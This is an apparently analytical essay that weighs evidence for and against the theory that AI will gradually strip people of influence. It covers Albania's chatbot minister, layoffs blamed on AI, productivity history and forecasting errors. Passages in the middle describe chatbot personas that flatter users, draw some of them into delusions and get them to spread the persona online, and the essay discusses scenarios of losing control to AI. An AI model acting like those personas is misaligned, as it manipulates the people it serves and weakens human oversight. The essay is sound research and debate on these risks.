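In August 2026, Jedlička argued that feedback in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh "exclusively" makes the risk worse. Jedlička's examples of people pushing back include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 over issues that included AI. The Luddites had little lasting effect, but Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals.

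"Exclusively" is too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances between the economy, culture and the state, and propose regulation, taxes and cultural norms to limit AI's influence. They don't estimate how strong these forces are compared with the pressures to adopt AI. The criticism fits *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* better. In that paper's scenario, economic losses weaken political institutions, political losses make regulation harder, cultural losses erode the values that would support resistance, and none of these losses provokes people to fight back.

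*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that correction could happen more quietly, because people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who use it well. It also argues that a slow process gives people time to understand what is happening and respond, possibly with AI's help. Neither mechanism is certain to work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly points out that the direction and strength of feedback have to be established separately for each system.

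Counter-reactions make a null result less informative, much as low statistical power does. Suppose that in the first example, unions, regulators or customers have a 50% chance of cancelling the effect on employment if the gradual reading is true. The probability of a null under that reading is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a null lowers the probability of the gradual reading only to 24%.

However, 17 of those 24 points are now on pressure that is real but held back by people, and the other 7 are on real pressure that nobody is holding back. Someone who explains a null by resistance can keep more of their belief that the pressure exists, but has less reason to expect it to end in disempowerment. If counter-reactions were not possible, the same null would have left 16% on unrestrained pressure, rather than 7%.

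How worrying the 17 points are depends on whether the resistance lasts, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Researchers could check whether unions and consumer campaigns win less often as AI takes over more of an industry's work. If success rates hold steady even where AI does most of the work, that would be evidence for Jedlička's view.

Positive findings also become harder to interpret, because people can react to them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect AI. If a study of lost entry-level jobs led governments to protect those jobs, a forecast based on it would fail even though the study had been right about the pressure on them.

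Jedlička's own account is no easier to test. It gives no timing and allows for an extended period in which events follow the gradual scenarios before sudden unrest interrupts them. Years without serious resistance would therefore not refute it. For a fair comparison, Jedlička would need to set limits too, such as how much of an occupation AI could replace before a lack of organised opposition counted against the account.

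### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

A critic could object that these ways of explaining away a null result leave nothing that could count against the theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to a different argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones. They published this on the website of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so they have an interest in the question.

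The investor Marc Andreessen makes a broader version of the charge. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religious speculation than to science, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof.

By Barnett and colleagues' standard, the charge of untestability is largely right about the threshold reading for now, since that reading predicts almost nothing about present AI. The charge is wrong about the gradual reading and anticipatory disinvestment. A single null result in the first example cut belief in the gradual reading nearly in half, and steady investment in the relevant skills would count against anticipatory disinvestment. But supporters can make even these claims untestable by moving to the threshold reading whenever a result disappoints them. A sympathetic paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control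 to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also warns that people might not detect the loss of control until they have already ceded their authority. If that is right, failing to see a loss is weak evidence that there is none.

The best reply is that a claim should be judged by how strongly the evidence supports it, not by whether it can be falsified, as Norton (2025) argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. The flat-earth theory is easy to falsify, because it implies enormous distances between the southern tips of Africa and South America, but it is not good science. The idea that matter consists of atoms was correct, but it was untestable for most of its history because atoms were too small to detect. The threshold reading is also untestable now, but it would become testable if AI reached the threshold.

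This reply is a reason not to dismiss the threshold reading, but it does not make that reading more probable. Norton describes early atomism as plausible speculation without significant evidence. A decisive test of the threshold reading might still come too late for anyone to act on the result.

Norton still regards unfalsifiability as a warning sign that either a proposal has too little connection with experience for any evidence to bear on it, or evidence has already refuted it and its supporters are evading the result. Setting expiry dates for the three excuses addresses the second problem. Supporters of the threshold reading can address the first by looking for indirect evidence about its premises. If governments that depend less on their citizens' taxes and labour treat their citizens no worse, after allowing for other differences between countries, the central mechanism looks weaker,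 whatever AI can do in 2026.

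## Errors of declaring the theory confirmed or refuted too early

Bayes' rule only helps people who describe the evidence correctly. People can mistake a striking news story for confirmation of gradual disempowerment, or a few uneventful years for a refutation.

In 2025, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author collected recent events that looked like warning signs, including Albania's appointment of an AI system as a government minister, AI companies' political spending, and chatbot personas that spread from user to user. How much these events support the theory depends on what its proponents had predicted, what happened next, and whether rival accounts predicted the same thing.

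### Albania's AI minister

Kulveit and colleagues expected governments to hand more of their work to AI, but named no country or date. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of the cabinet. The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders". If Diella had done so, officials would have lost some of their power over public money to software.

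The appointment changed much less than that. The decree made Rama personally responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). A *New York Times* report in Alfapress said that in practice Diella helped citizens apply for government services online, and that it did not yet summarise bids for tenders. Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported that in November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, Rama presented a new procurement system in which Diella would have a part. It would collect companies' records from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to gather certificates themselves. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes Diella as still being prepared for work on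 specifications and bids, and promises that humans will continue to make the decisions.

The concentration-of-power account explains the case at least as well. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, but this charge goes beyond the evidence. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. However, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone.

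Once Diella evaluates real bids, researchers could examine cases where its recommendation differs from what ministers want. If ministers get their way by changing its instructions, they have gained power over officials and bidders. If ministers cannot understand or overrule Diella, that would be evidence for gradual disempowerment.

### Political money and chatbot personas

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new group with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that economic power from AI would turn into political power. However, one co-author had usually illustrated this with AI systems doing the lobbying, and acknowledged that the reality was more mundane, with people spending money to protect their investments.

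The AI industry's political spending is barely evidence for gradual disempowerment. Other industries have long spent money on politics, and the concentration-of-power account also predicts that AI companies would, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. AI money has also gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. The spending would be evidence for gradual disempowerment if AI systems chose which candidates to support and the donors could no longer follow or change those choices.

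The chatbot personas are a stronger case because the prediction came first. In March 2025, the co-author and colleagues argued that selection would eventually produce AI personas that seek influence. A persona that gets its users to post its words online will appear in more conversations, and later in more training data. Within months, people documented personas that drew some users into delusions and got them to post text on Reddit that could bring out the same persona in other chats.

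However, the prediction's only deadline was "eventually," and it didn't specify how common such personas would be, so it was easy to fulfill. Microsoft's "Sydney" had already spread in a similar way in 2023. People found the documented cases by looking for them, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such personas are. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot that flatters its users will encourage whatever they already find exciting, including mystical talk about AI.

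Many of the cases involved OpenAI's model GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days when users protested, and retired it in February 2026. Users' attachment therefore kept the model in service for another six months. This is a small example of people protecting an AI they like, although OpenAI could still switch it off.

The co-author also predicted that the problem would get worse, because newer models would learn from the text earlier personas left online. Researchers can test this by giving successive models the same opening messages and counting how often the personas appear. A steady fall in the count would suggest companies are correcting the problem faster than selection is reinforcing it.

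### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists count 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so AI would account for only about 0.3% of US layoffs even if all these cuts were American and really due to AI.

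The count of layoffs attributed to AI relies on companies' own explanations, and investors prefer AI to most other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Oxford Economics suspects some companies of blaming AI for layoffs caused by past over-hiring, to present them as good news. A company may also cut jobs before AI can do the work. The research firm Forrester calls both practices "AI-washing", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that there was some AI-washing and some real displacement, but could not say how much of each.

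Companies give different explanations for layoffs in legal documents. Employers planning mass layoffs in New York must notify the state, and can select "technological innovation or automation" as a reason. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the year or so to February 2026, and none selected that reason. The companies may have wanted to avoid bad publicity, so the filings do not rule out AI as a factor.

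The monthly figures are also erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI improved over those five months, so its ability to replace workers does not easily explain the 97% fall. A few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies prefer to give for layoffs, would more easily explain it.

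Some of these layoffs are better evidence of what executives expect from AI than of its effects so far. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced. The two figures are not comparable, because only the 2% is restricted to large cuts. Executives who cut jobs because of what they expect from AI are doing something close to anticipatory disinvestment, though the survey does not show whether they also spent less on training.

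The count also leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate that AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the average number of announced cuts. The 208,000 figure may therefore understate the jobs lost to AI, even if it overstates the layoffs AI caused. In August, Goldman described the effects as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. A memo that circulated in late October said the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

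Even a perfect count of layoffs would not confirm gradual disempowerment, because the adjustment view predicts layoffs too.

### Computers, electricity and delayed effects

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since 1973, roughly half the earlier postwar rate. Oliner and Sichel (2000) found that growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year in the early 1990s to 2.6% in the late 1990s, and attributed about two thirds of the increase to making and using information technology. The surge faded around 2005. Both the people who dismissed computers in 1987 and those who concluded in 1999 that faster growth was permanent had judged too early.

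Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly electric motors spread through American factories. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they took about two more decades to reach half. At first, factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor, so that owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work. In the 1920s, productivity growth in US manufacturing was about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade, and David linked about half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

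Delayed effects can also come from how statisticians measure output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and their firm then assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around a new technology. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, because the statistics do not count the redesign as output. If the redesign later lets the 100 workers make 120 units a day, the statistics show a large gain but leave out the earlier investment. After counting such hidden investment in computers and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that US productivity was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017.

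The lack of a large productivity gain four years after ChatGPT is weak evidence about AI's eventual effects, because electric power had also done almost nothing for factory productivity after four years. But AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. Lichtenberg reports that 25% of US business establishments now use it, though such use can mean little more than one employee with a chatbot. If adoption is faster, "it takes decades" should also stop being a good explanation sooner.

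The historical cases are also biased toward technologies whose promised gains arrived, such as electricity and computers, because people tell fewer stories about those whose gains never came.

A delayed productivity gain is different from a delayed loss of influence. American workers in fully electrified car factories organised some of the most successful strikes of the 1930s. The history of electrification therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion at least as well as it supports gradual disempowerment.

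Layoffs can also lag behind automation because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, a pattern found by Goldman's Joseph Briggs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If that pattern holds, a calm job market before the next recession would be only weak evidence against displacement by AI. During a recession, researchers could make the opposite mistake and declare displacement confirmed too early, because companies would be cutting jobs for many reasons at once. They could wait for the recovery and see whether jobs that AI can do come back more slowly than similar jobs that it cannot do.

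### Alarms that failed or ran late

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. AI had become useful for many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. AI may still come to read images better than radiologists do, but it wouldn't follow that hospitals should stop training them.

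Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated, and used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They were estimating what would become technically possible, but many reports treated the result as a forecast that machines would take almost half of all jobs. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the different tasks people do within each occupation and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk.

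The United States had about 20 million more jobs in 2023 than in 2013, when the estimate was made, which refutes the popular version of it. The actual estimate concerns what could technically be automated by about 2033, so it remains open. In August 2026, Frey himself told The Irish Times (2026) that he had seen no compelling evidence that companies blaming layoffs on AI were automating a lot of work, and that he thought many of the layoff announcements were meant to impress investors.

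Both alarms were based on a hasty inference from what a machine might do to how many people employers would need. The theory of gradual disempowerment adds a second inference, that people will lose influence as employers need fewer of them. A forecast can therefore be right about jobs but wrong about influence.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of effects

People have recently made the opposite error about AI's capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic.

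Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

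Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on these measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%.

People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its effects on society. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared. They were far too cautious about capability but roughly right about the economy. This is modest evidence for slow diffusion, because the economy has responded less to each advance than they would have expected if they had known how fast AI would improve.

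National employment figures give only modest evidence about whether a forecast was right, because small effects are hard to see in them. Suppose forecasters expected AI to eliminate 0.2% of jobs by 2026, and it eliminated 0.6%. They would have been wrong by a factor of three, yet the national figures would barely show it. To find such errors, researchers would need forecasts about particular groups, such as beginners in occupations exposed to AI.

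Revenue is somewhat closer to social effects than a mathematics score is, because it shows that customers are paying for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This is good evidence that people underestimated demand, but it does not show whether customers use AI to replace people or whether anyone has lost influence.

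Todd's findings matter more for the threshold reading. Someone who was unconcerned because AI seemed decades from matching people at most work should now expect that reading to become testable sooner. But the findings give them no new reason to think that people will lose influence once AI reaches that level.

### Whether to wait for clearer evidence

Declaring the theory confirmed too early can cause some of the harm the theory predicts. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have too few and would depend more on AI, whether or not it was good enough. Training replacements would take about a decade. False alarms also make people less willing to listen to later warnings.

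Dismissing the theory too early wastes the period when people can easily protect their influence. Influence they lose might be harder to recover later, or it might be gone permanently. A small probability of permanent loss can justify some precautions.

More expensive precautions need stronger evidence. Suppose a hospital would lose $20 million if its AI failed for a long time and its radiologists could no longer work without it. Having them regularly read some scans unaided might cost $200,000 a year, which is worth paying if it reduces the yearly chance of the loss by more than one percentage point. A complete ban on AI that cost $10 million a year would have to reduce that chance by more than 50 points. The hospital could reasonably choose regular practice while still doubting the theory, but it would need very strong evidence to choose the ban.

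*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most work on the problem can wait, because people will understand a slow process better once it is under way. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, and whoever was behind it would resist attempts to stop it. If everyone were about to lose control, they would all have a strong reason to prevent it.

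The opposing argument is that people may not discover that they have lost an ability until they try to use it. In early 2020, many rich countries found that they could not make enough face masks. Production had moved abroad over many years, and few people noticed a problem while imports kept arriving. Factories expanded within months, so this loss was reversible, but professional judgement takes much longer to rebuild. Losing it can also weaken the ability to respond. For example, a regulator that has let AI take over its analysis may no longer employ anyone who could spot a mistake in it.

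In the notes' best attempt to defend the theory, people might fail to notice that they are losing power because they come to prefer AI that plays down the danger and treat warnings as attacks on their status. A reply to the notes adds the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government uses it. Another reader objects that English kings did notice they were losing power. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Noticing did not save them, so their example is poor support for the idea that people can safely wait.

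Waiting looks safer if ordinary signs, such as complaints and rising error rates, reveal losses while they are still easy to reverse. Complaints from Klarna's customers and Commonwealth Bank's union, for example, led both companies to bring back human staff. The case for acting early looks stronger if tests in which people work without AI keep finding losses that nobody had reported, especially if recovery takes longer each time.

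One experiment is already a reason to act early. The Turkish students who did worse in mathematics after practising with an ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Schoolchildren may judge their own skills less well than professionals do, but employers could check whether declines go unnoticed at work by asking managers, before each trial without AI, to predict how well their staff will do. If the predictions are usually accurate, managers will probably notice a decline in time. If staff regularly do much worse than predicted, a lack of visible problems is not a good reason to wait.
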